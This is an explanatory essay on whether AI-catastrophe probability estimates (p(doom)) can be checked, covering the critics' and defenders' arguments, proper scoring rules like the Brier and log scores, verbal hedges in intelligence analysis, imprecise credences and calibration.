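# Can Forecasts of AI Catastrophe Be Held to Account? Prediction Logs, Calibration Scores and Bets

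## The argument that a number can be checked and a hedge cannot

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, company employees, non-profit staff and writers who worry that advanced AI systems will escape human control or help people do enormous harm, and who work to prevent it. Many members estimate the chance that AI kills everyone as a percentage, which they informally call p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Critics call these figures guesses. Defenders answer that a numerical guess has an advantage over a vague warning because other people can check it.

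A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in rain tomorrow thinks a dry day is nine times as likely as a wet one. p(doom) is one person's credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The Cosmos Institute points out in *Not Even Wrong* that television viewers tend to hear p(doom) as an estimate of the danger itself, when it reports how strongly the speaker believes in the danger. A hedge is a statement of uncertainty with no number in it, such as that AI "may" pose serious risks or that catastrophe "cannot be ruled out".

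Both kinds of statement reached a mass audience in September 2026, after a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed Coxon and gave a credence for human extinction, writing, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." The same week, Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and had just joined its board, wrote about humanity losing control of a superintelligence. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes him as writing that "most people could die" if that happened. No later event could contradict this hedge, because even if humanity lost control and everybody lived, it would still be true that most people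 could have died.

Hubinger's figure is easier to check, though not as easy as it looks. "Over 10%" is a minimum rather than a single number. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) gives the deadline as 2030, but ten years from the post is 2036. "Doom" is even less precise. A commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a thread on the community's forum LessWrong, complained that the word conflates AI takeover, human extinction and the loss of all future value, which likely have quite different probabilities.

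### The critics' charge

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, make the fullest case against these numbers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They write that if they announced an 80% probability of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would act on it. People would ask for the evidence, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people should do the same when the forecast is about AI.

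An inductive estimate, one of two kinds a forecaster can offer, rests on past cases. An insurer, for example, prices a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form the "reference class". Choosing the class always takes some judgment, but for car accidents a different choice might change the estimate by only about 20%, which insurers can tolerate. For extinction by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on the two unknowns, whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI and whether anyone could control it.

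A deductive estimate is derived from a trusted model of how the event happens. Asteroids are their example of an extinction risk that people can estimate. Astronomers can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed, while physics and data from nuclear tests indicate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. AI risk depends on technical progress and on what governments do, and there is no comparable model of either.

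Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this leaves only the forecaster's own judgment, and they call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to how widely the estimates vary. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting competitions) tried to persuade one another about threats to humanity. The middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the written rationales and found few quantitative models and mostly the kind of speculation that anyone might offer about superintelligent machines.

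Some people who give these numbers agree with this description. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern neural networks, has given a figure of 10% to 20%. He also told CNN that people who offer such estimates are "just giving you their gut feeling", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Shendruk's popular version of the charge is that p(doom) is "a hunch with a percent sign" and that the public is being asked to trust the speaker's reputation instead of a method.

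Narayanan and Kapoor object on political grounds as well as to the evidence. A tipster need not explain his odds on the Kentucky Derby, because people can ignore them, but a government that restricts the open release of AI models because of a forecast burdens people who never agreed to the forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so a policymaker who relies on a probability must be able to justify it to the public, and the forecaster must supply the justification. They accept that one can in principle assign a probability to a unique event, and they do not object to forecasts of AI risk as academic work or as a guide for private decisions. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, sums up their later essay, "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), as placing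 AI in the same line as electricity and the car. The essay keeps the same contrast with the actuarial data behind insurance, according to a summary by the Austin ML Journal Club (2025).

### The reply and its ancestry

Scott Alexander, a blogger whom much of the community reads, defends numerical forecasts in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. In his example, if an expert who has studied whether people can reach Mars by 2050 says only that it is "unlikely", a space agency can't tell whether the expert means 5% or 25%, which might call for different plans. Adding "very" and "somewhat" gives perhaps four grades of likelihood, while whole percentages give a hundred. Alexander argues that without numbers, people who have thought hard about AI would still have opinions about how likely disaster is, but would express them less well.

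Narayanan and Kapoor's own essay supports this to some extent. Its closing advice is that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk, the risk of extinction or something as final). That is a forecast about an unprecedented matter with no number attached.

Alexander uses forecasters' records to show that a clearly stated guess can carry information. Samotsvety, a team of highly rated forecasters, might tell a client that a president has a 17% chance of impeachment. That figure is not a frequency calculated from past presidents, but events to which the team gives a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time. A client who used its numbers would do better over the years than one who picked numbers at random.

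This way of thinking comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent about twenty years scoring experts on political and economic questions. Most of the questions had three possible answers, and the experts on average picked the right one less than a third of the time, according to the introduction to Lehrer's interview with Tetlock. A small group did somewhat better than chance, and Alexander reported this finding to the community's readers in a review on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex. Tetlock could score the experts because they had answered fixed questions. Famous pundits mostly avoid being scored. They make "vague verbiage forecasts" that they can later present as correct whatever happens, according to *Revolutionizing the interviewing of alpha pundits* (2015), a paper from the Good Judgment Project, the forecasting study that Tetlock co-led. His remedy was the tournament,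 which makes people give explicit probabilities for well-defined outcomes within set periods "so you can keep score", as Tetlock (2015) put it in *Edge Master Class 2015*.

The idea that forecasters should have something at stake goes back at least to *Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson 1990). Hanson complained that academics are rewarded more for telling a good story than for being right, and he proposed that scientists literally "stake their reputation" through betting markets on disputed questions. His example is Alfred Wegener, who published the theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an outcast before geologists accepted it. In Hanson's imagined market, Wegener offers to bet a token sum at odds of 1 to 4, implying that the theory has at least a 20% chance of vindication. Opponents who think it impossible must bet against him to push the odds down, because ridicule or silence would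 leave the 20% in place. A body of geologists rules on the matter a century later.

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, proposed a "Betting Norm". As Bet On It's *What's Libertarian About Betting?* describes it, any public figure who refuses to bet large sums on his literal statements becomes a laughingstock, and exaggeration dies out. Caplan responded to the objection that this would tax ideas by arguing in *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* that it taxes false ideas, and also people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when listeners correct them. The American Prospect's *Pundit Accountability Project* acknowledged the proposal's appeal and suggested a milder alternative, an organisation that would tally pundits' testable predictions and publish the results a year later.

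### The reply as five premises

Put together, these strands make an argument. (A question "resolves" when events settle it by criteria that the forecasters fixed beforehand.)

1. Other people can score a credence once the question resolves, and they cannot score a hedge.
2. People who change a credence do so visibly. A move from 5% to 20% has a size and a date; a move from "may" to "might well" has hardly any size at all.
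3. People can bet on their credences, and so lose money when they are wrong.
4. The AI safety community does these things: it scores its forecasts, revises them in the open and bets on them.
5. A good record on questions that have resolved lends credit to claims about questions that have not.

The conclusion is that an outsider should give more weight to the community's p(doom) figures than to bare guesses or to the hedges that would replace those figures.

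Premises 1 to 3 concern what numbers make possible, and a person could accept all three without ever keeping a log. Premise 1 relies on scoring rules, formulas that grade a stated probability against what happened. Premise 4 is a claim about how people behave, which the evidence could refute, and the community disagrees even about whether to share p(doom) figures. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has put his own figure above 95% and has bet Caplan on the end of the world, would rather people did not exchange the number at all. In the LessWrong thread, he objects that the chance of doom depends on what people do about it, and that two people with the same figure may have very different pictures of the danger. He also objects that most people lack the training in calibration (matching one's percentages to how often things happen) that would make their number meaningful.

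Premise 5 addresses a gap in Tetlock's remedy, which was to tie the forecast to something measurable, set a deadline and wait. Harford (2026) observes in *The problem with P(doom)* that waiting is unsatisfactory when the forecast is the death of all humans. Nobody would be alive to fault Hubinger for having said 10% when he should have said 90%. The only outcomes that could support his number are those of other questions.

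### Answering to outcomes and answering to reasons

This dispute involves two ideas of accountability. In the first, people are accountable for outcomes. They say beforehand what they expect, and others compare it with what happens. Their method does not matter, so someone who called elections correctly for thirty years by a method nobody understood would pass. In the second, people are accountable for their reasons. They lay out their evidence and the reasoning that connects it to the claim, so that a doubter can inspect both and say where they fail. A judge is accountable in this way because the losing side can read the written opinion and appeal.

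Under the five premises, forecasters are accountable for how well their numbers match outcomes, but Narayanan and Kapoor ask for the reasons behind the numbers. A defender who is asked why a forecast is 10% and replies that forecasters keep score has not answered the question, at least on the face of it.

Alexander argues that a probability is the output of a reasoning process, so reporting that Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, puts AI catastrophe at 20% refers people to Bengio's arguments, which anyone can read. That is fair, but the figure itself conveys very little of the reasoning or evidence behind it. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates this with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. Judging by the visible faces, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. The evidence positively supports only 1/6,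 since you know of just one star, but the chance could be as high as 4/6 if all the hidden faces have stars. Someone who reports "1/3" has concealed that half the die is unknown, and Lohn thinks nearly all of the uncertainty about AI is of this kind. Alexander would answer that a probability was never meant to convey how much one knows. A fair coin and a coin with an unknown bias both get 50%, and a listener who wants to know how much evidence supports the figure can ask.

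When experts state a probability in their own field, listeners mostly don't ask where it came from, because they assume that a well-understood procedure produced it, as with rain forecasts and the odds of surviving surgery. Valentine (2026) makes this point in a LessWrong post, *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, and compares the case to a financial adviser who tells you that your portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust and later admits to having guessed. You would be angry even if the guess was sincere. So the public may think the number rests on reasons the expert could give, when at most it can be checked against outcomes. Saying "a small but serious chance" avoids this false impression but loses the estimate, and Valentine has no good substitute to recommend.

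A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected in the comments that if nobody can say how large the risk is, nobody can say that leaving AI development alone is safe. The two answer in a footnote that the burden of justification falls on those who want to restrict other people's freedom. That is a position in political philosophy, which a record of accurate forecasts could not settle.

The two kinds of accountability overlap, however. A long public record of good forecasts is a reason to believe the forecaster, and a sceptic can inspect it without following the forecaster's thinking. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in places. They call measuring forecasting skill "invaluable" in geopolitics, and they allow that someone who has predicted AI milestones well has given us evidence about the next one. But they refuse to extend this credit to predictions about extinction, an event they consider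 too unlike anything forecasters have been scored on, and too rare for a score to test. On their own terms, then, a record could supply part of the justification they ask for, if the community has one and it bears on extinction.

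## How a credence is scored, and whether a hedge can be

Premise 1 is that other people can score a credence but not a hedge. Scoring a credence takes a scoring rule, and the most obvious one fails because it rewards exaggeration. Under this rule, the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the forecaster's penalty is the gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Someone who reports a true credence of 10% gets a penalty of 0.9 one time in ten and 0.1 the other nine times, an average of 0.18. By saying 0% instead, the same person would get a penalty of 1 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.10.

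A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true credence, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse expected score. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) gives the formal definition, in which forecasters use their true credence to compute the expected score of each report. The best-known strictly proper rules are the Brier score and the log score.

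### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over questions. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

To see why honesty is the best policy, let p be the forecaster's true credence and q the number the forecaster states. With probability p the event happens and the score is (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it doesn't, and the score is q². The expected score is therefore

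p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

The slope of this expression with respect to q is −2p(1 − q) + 2(1 − p)q, which simplifies to 2(q − p). It is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so the expected score is lowest at q = p. The expression also equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Even an honest forecaster has an expected score of p(1 − p), because the event is uncertain, and stating a q different from p adds (q − p)².

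The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Higher is better, and a perfect score is 0. The expected score is

p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

with slope p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q). This is positive while q is below p and negative once q is above it, so the expected score is highest at q = p.

Here is how both rules treat someone whose true credence is 10%.

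| Stated probability | Brier if it happens | Brier if not | Expected Brier | Log if it happens | Log if not | Expected log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 | −2.30 | −0.11 | −0.33 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | −∞ | 0 | −∞ |

Both scores favour reporting an honest credence, but under the Brier score a dishonest 0% does only slightly worse than the honest figure. Under the log score, a forecaster who says 0% about something that then happens has an infinitely bad average permanently, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) ran into this problem in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, which used 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project's tournaments. About 19% of the forecasts were 0% or 100%, and the researchers had to change these to 1% and 99% before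 they could compute log scores.

The choice of scoring rule matters most for small probabilities, where many p(doom) figures lie. Suppose someone with a true credence of 1% reports 0.1%. Their expected Brier score worsens by less than 1%, from 0.0099 to 0.00998, while their expected log score worsens by a quarter, from −0.056 to −0.070. A scorer using the Brier rule would need a very large number of questions to tell the two forecasts apart.

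There are infinitely many other strictly proper rules. If the sign of the Brier score is reversed so that higher is better, the best score forecasters can expect, plotted against their credence, is a bowl-shaped (strictly convex) curve, lowest at 50% and highest at 0% and 100%. Any fixed report, such as 10%, gets one score if the event happens and another if it doesn't, so its expected score plotted against credence is a straight line. The line for 10% touches the curve at 10% and lies below it everywhere else, so anyone with a different credence expects a lower score from reporting 10% than from reporting their actual credence. Singh and colleagues cite a theorem of Gneiting and Raftery (2007) that any strictly convex curve yields a strictly proper rule.

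These proofs assume that forecasters care only about their average score. Kiefer (2016), in *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles*, notes that the result typically fails when forecasters earn money according to their score and dislike risk. Under the Brier rule, reporting a probability nearer 50% narrows the gap between the good and bad payments, so a risk-averse forecaster has a reason to do it. It also takes many questions for scores to become informative. Friedman and colleagues point out that if a candidate given a 70% chance loses, it is hard to say whether the forecaster had poor judgment or bad luck.

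### A bare "may"

A scorer who reads that AI "may" kill everyone has no q to put into either formula. The scorer could supply one, but common hedges cover wide ranges of probability. In *How much better can we get*, Tetlock lists ranges of 2% to 56% for "it could happen", 31% to 69% for "maybe", and 22% to 89% for "a real possibility".

The speaker can choose what a vague forecast meant after the outcome is known. Someone who said "it could happen" can claim to have meant 56% if the event happens, for a Brier score of 0.19, and 2% if it doesn't, for a score of almost zero. If the event really has a 30% chance, an honest forecaster can expect a score of 0.21 at best, while the hedger can expect about 0.06.

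Misreading a hedge can also do harm before there is any outcome to score. Friedman and colleagues recall that in 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion would succeed at about 30%. The Chiefs wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were good. The officer who wrote the report had expected readers to take the phrase to mean "not too good".

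One way to score a worded forecast is to ask neutral readers what probability it implies. Lehner and colleagues (2012) tried this with analysts in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*. In one typical forecast, the private intelligence company Stratfor gave an Iranian cleric "a fair chance" of entering the country's Assembly of Experts. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, used the same method to compare worded intelligence reports with a prediction market inside the US intelligence community.

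A commentary on that comparison, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (2019), notes that the numbers readers took from the reports correlated strongly with the readers' own forecasts of the same events. The readers may have been writing down what they themselves expected. Scoring a hedge that has no number by asking readers to supply one may therefore measure the readers' accuracy instead of the report's.

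### Words tied to published numbers

Some institutions publish a table that defines the words they use for probability. The US Director of National Intelligence's table has seven grades, including "even chance" for 45% to 55% and "remote" for 1% to 5%. The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the whole US intelligence community, divides the scale into seven equal parts. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "likely" for a chance of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%.

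Readers may not understand the words as the table defines them. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) built an alternative scale from how people interpret the phrases, and found that it communicated better than the IPCC's. But a scorer needs only the table. If a report calls an event "likely" and the table was public beforehand, the scorer can take the midpoint of that word's range and score it like any other probability.

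Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, did something close to this with Canadian government intelligence reports that 15 analysts covering the Middle East and Africa wrote between March 2005 and December 2011. The finished reports expressed the forecasts only in words, but the internal drafts put a number out of ten beside each one, such as 1 for "very unlikely" and 9 for "almost certain". Two outside experts worked out what had happened, and Mandel and Barnes scored the 1,514 forecasts with clear outcomes and complete data.

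The mean Brier score was 0.074. Someone who gave every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that occurred, would have scored 0.240. The analysts put 94% of the events on the correct side of 50%, and their forecasts explained 76% of the variance in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best experts in Tetlock's long study of political forecasting. The analysts answered different questions from Tetlock's experts, and part of that gap may be because the analysts' questions were easier.

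The forecasts that Mandel and Barnes had to leave out are just as relevant to premise 1. About 16% of the analysts' unconditional forecasts had no number because they used words such as "could" or "might", which the analysts' own division considered too imprecise to translate. When Mandel and Barnes counted all of these as 50%, the mean Brier score rose to 0.097. In about a fifth of the forecasts that did have numbers, the analysts had described the event too loosely for anyone to say with confidence whether it had happened. Scoring therefore requires a clearly defined event as well as a number, and "doom" is often not clearly defined.

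In a larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), Mandel and Barnes examined 3,622 forecasts but could translate the verbal probabilities into numbers for only 2,013. Those forecasts were again accurate, though their probabilities were less extreme than they should have been. The other 44% couldn't be scored, so nobody knows how accurate they were.

Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy forecasters lose by using words on a scale instead of numbers. They used the Good Judgment Project's data, which covered 1,832 people and 380 yes-or-no questions about world politics between 2011 and 2015. They rounded each numerical forecast to the midpoint of the verbal category it fell in, then recalculated the Brier scores. They did this for the two seven-grade scales, for the three levels of "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence, and for phrases such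 as "we assess", which indicate only that the writer thinks something more likely than not. The table gives the average Brier score before rounding and the average percentage by which rounding made it worse.

| Forecasters | Brier score with numbers | Director of National Intelligence's scale | Seven equal grades | Three grades | Two grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
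| All forecasters | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Trained groups | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

For most people, a good seven-grade scale sacrifices very little accuracy. The superforecasters' percentage losses look so large partly because their original scores were so low. With two grades, a forecast of 2% for an event that doesn't happen is rounded to 25%, which raises its Brier score from 0.0004 to 0.0625. A few such questions inflate the average loss, and the superforecasters' median loss with two grades was lower, at 142%.

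These results qualify Scott Alexander's claim that percentages offer a hundred grades of likelihood where words offer about four. Friedman and colleagues' deliberately cautious estimate is that the average superforecaster could use about 11 grades before further precision stopped helping. Forecasters chose multiples of five percentage points about three quarters of the time. People could improve, though. Training, teamwork and practice were associated with more usable grades, while education and skill with numbers made no detectable difference.

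Rounding harmed superforecasters' scores far more for small probabilities than for those near 50%. On the scale of seven equal grades, "remote" covers everything up to 14%. Rounding within that grade worsened superforecasters' scores by 86% on average, compared with 2% for forecasts near 50%. For forecasters as a whole, rounding within the "remote" grade worsened scores by 3% on average and slightly improved the score on the median question, so fine distinctions between small probabilities added little unless superforecasters made them.

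That matters for p(doom), because the forecasts of the middle half of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament and of the median superforecaster would all be labelled "remote". Merging them might or might not lose information, depending on whether AI experts forecasting extinction are more like superforecasters or ordinary participants. We can't tell which from these data, in which participants made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed.

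### A range of probabilities

Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 5–50%. This is an imprecise credence, a range or set of probabilities rather than a single one. Because it contains numbers, it seems easier to score than a claim that catastrophe "may" happen.

The simplest way to score a forecast of 5–50% is to take its midpoint, 27.5%. Friedman and colleagues defend this for yes-or-no events. A forecaster who thinks the chance is equally likely to be anywhere between 5% and 50% should expect the event exactly as much as one who says 27.5%. Using the midpoint gives a Brier score of 0.53 if the catastrophe happens and 0.08 if it doesn't. But a forecaster who says 27–28% gets the same scores, so the width of the range, which was the whole reason for giving one, has no effect on the score.

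Ranges for quantities don't have this problem. Suppose you are forecasting when a technology will arrive, and you name a year that you think it has a 10% chance of beating. Kiefer proves that you minimize your expected penalty by naming that year honestly if the penalty is 0.1 for each year the technology arrives after it and 0.9 for each year it arrives before. The same method works for the upper end of your range. It works because your forecast can eventually be compared with the actual year of arrival. A range of 5–50% for the probability of extinction can't be scored this way, because the outcome is only whether extinction happens, not a probability to compare with the range.

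Singh and colleagues proved that no strictly proper rule exists for scoring such ranges directly. They call a rule proper if forecasters who hold a range expect to score at least as well by reporting it as by reporting anything else, whichever probability within the range they use to compute the expectation. They showed that any rule that meets this condition must give every possible report the same score, so it cannot reward honest reports more than others.

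For a yes-or-no event, the argument compares two honest forecasters. The first knows nothing and reports 0–100%. Since 10% lies inside that range, this forecaster, calculating with 10%, must expect "0–100%" to score at least as well as "10%". The second has a precise credence of 10% and, also calculating with 10%, must expect "10%" to score at least as well as "0–100%". Both can be true only if the two reports have the same expected score. The same reasoning applies at every credence, so a report of total ignorance always has the same expected score as an honest precise forecast.

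The bowl-shaped graph of precise forecasters' best expected scores shows why this cannot work. A report of "0–100%" earns one amount if the event happens and another if it doesn't, so its expected score, plotted against the event's probability, is a straight line. The best expected scores for precise forecasters would have to lie on that line. But a strict penalty for misstatement requires a curve that lies above each of its tangent lines except where they touch. If the graph is straight instead, a forecaster who believes 10% can say 90% without lowering their expected score. A similar comparison extends the result to narrower ranges such as 5–50%.

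Philosophers and statisticians had been finding results of this kind for over a decade, and Singh and colleagues summarise three. Seidenfeld and colleagues (2012) proved that a scorer must either give up strict incentives for honesty or accept that some imprecise forecasts will score worse than more precise ones whatever the outcome. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2015) stressed that this trade-off can reward false precision. Schoenfield (2017) showed that any continuous scoring rule either is trivial or fails to match forecasts to frequencies in natural cases.

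To get around their own theorem, Singh and colleagues drop the assumption that forecasters report without knowing how anyone will use the range. A decision-maker, such as a ministry, needs a way to act on a range like 5–50%. It might average the two ends or plan for the worst. If the ministry announces its method in advance, forecasters can evaluate their own prospects, and honesty becomes optimal. It isn't strictly optimal, because a forecaster could do just as well by reporting only the part of the range that affects the ministry's decision. So the ministry instead announces a lottery over methods and waits for the report before drawing one. It then pays the forecaster a share of what it gains from the resulting decision. Since the lottery could draw any weighting of the two ends, the forecaster does best only by reporting both honestly.

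This works mathematically, but it is demanding. Forecasters must agree to weigh their own uncertainty by the ministry's lottery, and the score on any particular draw is still that of a single number. When someone announces a range for p(doom) on a podcast, there is no ministry to run a lottery or pay them.

Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, also tie the score to a decision, but they assume that the decision-maker always guards against the worst case in the range. The forecast's score is the loss that follows from the chosen action. Suppose a safeguard costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100. Given a forecast of 5–50%, a cautious agency acts on the 50%, which implies an expected loss of 50, and buys the safeguard. It would do the same given 40–50%, or simply 50%, so all three forecasts get the same score, and a forecaster who invented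 the lower end would not be penalized.

None of this shows that 27.5% is a more truthful answer than 5–50%. Fröhlich and Williamson describe a series of flips of a coin whose bias keeps changing. A range describes the series well, though no single probability does. Singh and colleagues give the example of several weather stations whose data imply different chances of rain. A forecaster who reports the average instead of the spread hides the stations' disagreement. Some philosophers, including Jason Konek, think the impossibility results reflect what imprecision is like and give no reason to abandon imprecise credences.

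That seems logically right to me, because a limit on scoring is no evidence about what anyone should believe. But the limit has a practical consequence. Over many questions, a scorer could check that events a forecaster put at 5–50% happened between 5% and 50% of the time. But anyone can pass that test by widening the range, and the theorem rules out a proper score that would penalize them for doing so.

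### Belief and Plausibility

In a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn argues against p(doom) and proposes replacing it with two numbers, Belief and Plausibility. The proposal draws on a theory of evidence that the statistician Glenn Shafer published in 1976. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. For the die with three hidden faces, Belief in a star is 1/6 and Plausibility is 4/6. When nothing is hidden, both equal the ordinary probability.

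A courtroom example shows how this differs from probability. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard, the accusation supports a Belief of 80% in his guilt. The remaining 20% is ignorance rather than Belief in his innocence, because an unreliable witness gives no information either way.

Lohn suggests describing an expert's view of AI catastrophe with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen (Belief), certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Plausibility is Belief plus ignorance. To recover a probability, Lohn divides Belief by the sum of the two certainties. An expert with 0.25 for, 0.75 against and no ignorance has a probability of 25%. So does an expert with 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 ignorance. Plausibility is 0.25 for the first expert and 0.997 for the second, but a policymaker who heard "25%" from both would miss the difference.

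The same arithmetic can make a large disagreement look smaller. In one study, a group of sceptics put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1%, and a group of worried forecasters put it at 25%, which is 250 times higher. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief, 0.0005, and differ only over the evidence against catastrophe and how much they don't know, though nobody asked them whether this was so.

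Belief and Plausibility are hard to score. If they are the lower and upper limits of a probability, they form a range, and the impossibility theorem applies. Lohn warns that they aren't always such limits, particularly when experts conflict. Scoring is then even harder, because it is unclear what outcome would count against them.

A scorer could convert the three numbers into a probability with Lohn's formula and use the Brier score. The two experts at 25% would then get the same score, and their ignorance, which the method is meant to express, would not affect it. The conversion also fails in cases that Lohn discusses. An expert who assigns 0.2 to catastrophe, nothing against it and 0.8 to ignorance ends up with a probability of 100%. If no catastrophe occurred, this tentative expert would receive an infinite penalty under the log score.

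Combining experts' estimates adds another difficulty. Lohn imagines two experts, one 15% confident of catastrophe and the other 20%. If the remainder in each case is ignorance, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 0.32. If the remainder is instead assigned to no catastrophe, the combined Belief is 0.042 under one standard rule and 0.03 under another. Lohn calls this variety of rules and results an important shortcoming.

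Lohn intends the new measures to help people think and talk about the risk. Lohn does not claim they would be more accurate than probabilities, and there are too few AI catastrophes to find out. Policymakers would still ask experts for a probability, but would also ask how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against. The answers would be of little help in scoring forecasts, but they would be useful to Narayanan and Kapoor, who want the reasons behind the number, because an expert who rates the evidence can be asked to produce it.

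## Calibration and the yearly prediction log

Scott Alexander keeps the best-known prediction log in the AI safety community, and he grades it on calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. If his calibration is good, about 70% of the claims to which he assigns a 70% probability come true. An accurate forecaster also needs discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't, which even someone with perfect calibration can lack entirely.

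### Two weather forecasters

Suppose it rains on 40 days out of 100. Ann forecasts a 40% chance of rain every morning. Her calibration is perfect, because it rains on 40% of the days when she says 40%, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Ben says 80% on half of the days and 20% on the other half. It rains on 35 of his 50 "80%" days and on 5 of his 50 "20%" days. Ben overstates the chance of rain by ten percentage points every time, but his forecasts are much more useful than Ann's because they show which days are more likely to be wet.

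Ben also gets the better Brier score. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy worked out how to split that score into parts. Put all the forecasts with the same stated probability f into a group, and let o be the share of that group's events that happened. Let b be the share of all the events that happened. Then

Brier score = average of (f − o)² − average of (o − b)² + b(1 − b),

where bigger groups count for more in the averages. The first term is the calibration error. The second grows as the groups' outcomes move away from the overall rate, so it rewards a forecaster for separating wet days from dry ones. The third depends only on the events and is the same for everybody who answers the same questions.

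| | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty of the events | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Ben | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Once Ben notices his error, he can subtract ten points from every forecast and score 0.15. Ann has no comparable error to correct, so she could improve her score only by learning more about the weather.

Ann knew how often it rains, but Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can be calibrated in the long run without knowing anything about the subject. Their method uses only past forecasts and outcomes, and it works whatever happens, even if an adversary who knows the method chooses the weather. The forecaster has to randomise, because the adversary could defeat any fixed rule by choosing rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and sunshine whenever it wasn't.

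Foster later published a simplified version. The forecaster uses only round numbers (0%, 10%, 20% and so on) and records how often rain follows each. If rain has followed one of them about as often as it should, the forecaster uses that number again. Otherwise there must be two neighbours, say 30% and 40%, where rain has come too often after the lower one and too seldom after the higher one, because rain can't come too seldom after a forecast of 0% or too often after 100%. The forecaster picks between the two at random. Rain would improve the record at 40% and worsen it at 30%, and a dry day would do the opposite. With suitable odds, the two effects cancel on average whatever the adversary does, and the errors shrink as a share of all the forecasts.

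Nobody suspects real forecasters of doing this, but the theorem shows that a good calibration graph alone is no evidence that the forecaster understands the subject.

### Practising calibration

The usual calibration exercise uses trivia questions. You give a range that you are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile, do the same for 19 other quantities, and count how many of your ranges contain the answer. If you are well calibrated, about 18 will. Most people's ranges are much too narrow. When Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students for ranges with only a 2% chance of missing the true value, 426 of 1,000 true values fell outside them. Training apps automate the exercise and plot the results. One of them, *Calibrate Your Judgment*, received funding from Open Philanthropy, a large donor to AI safety work.

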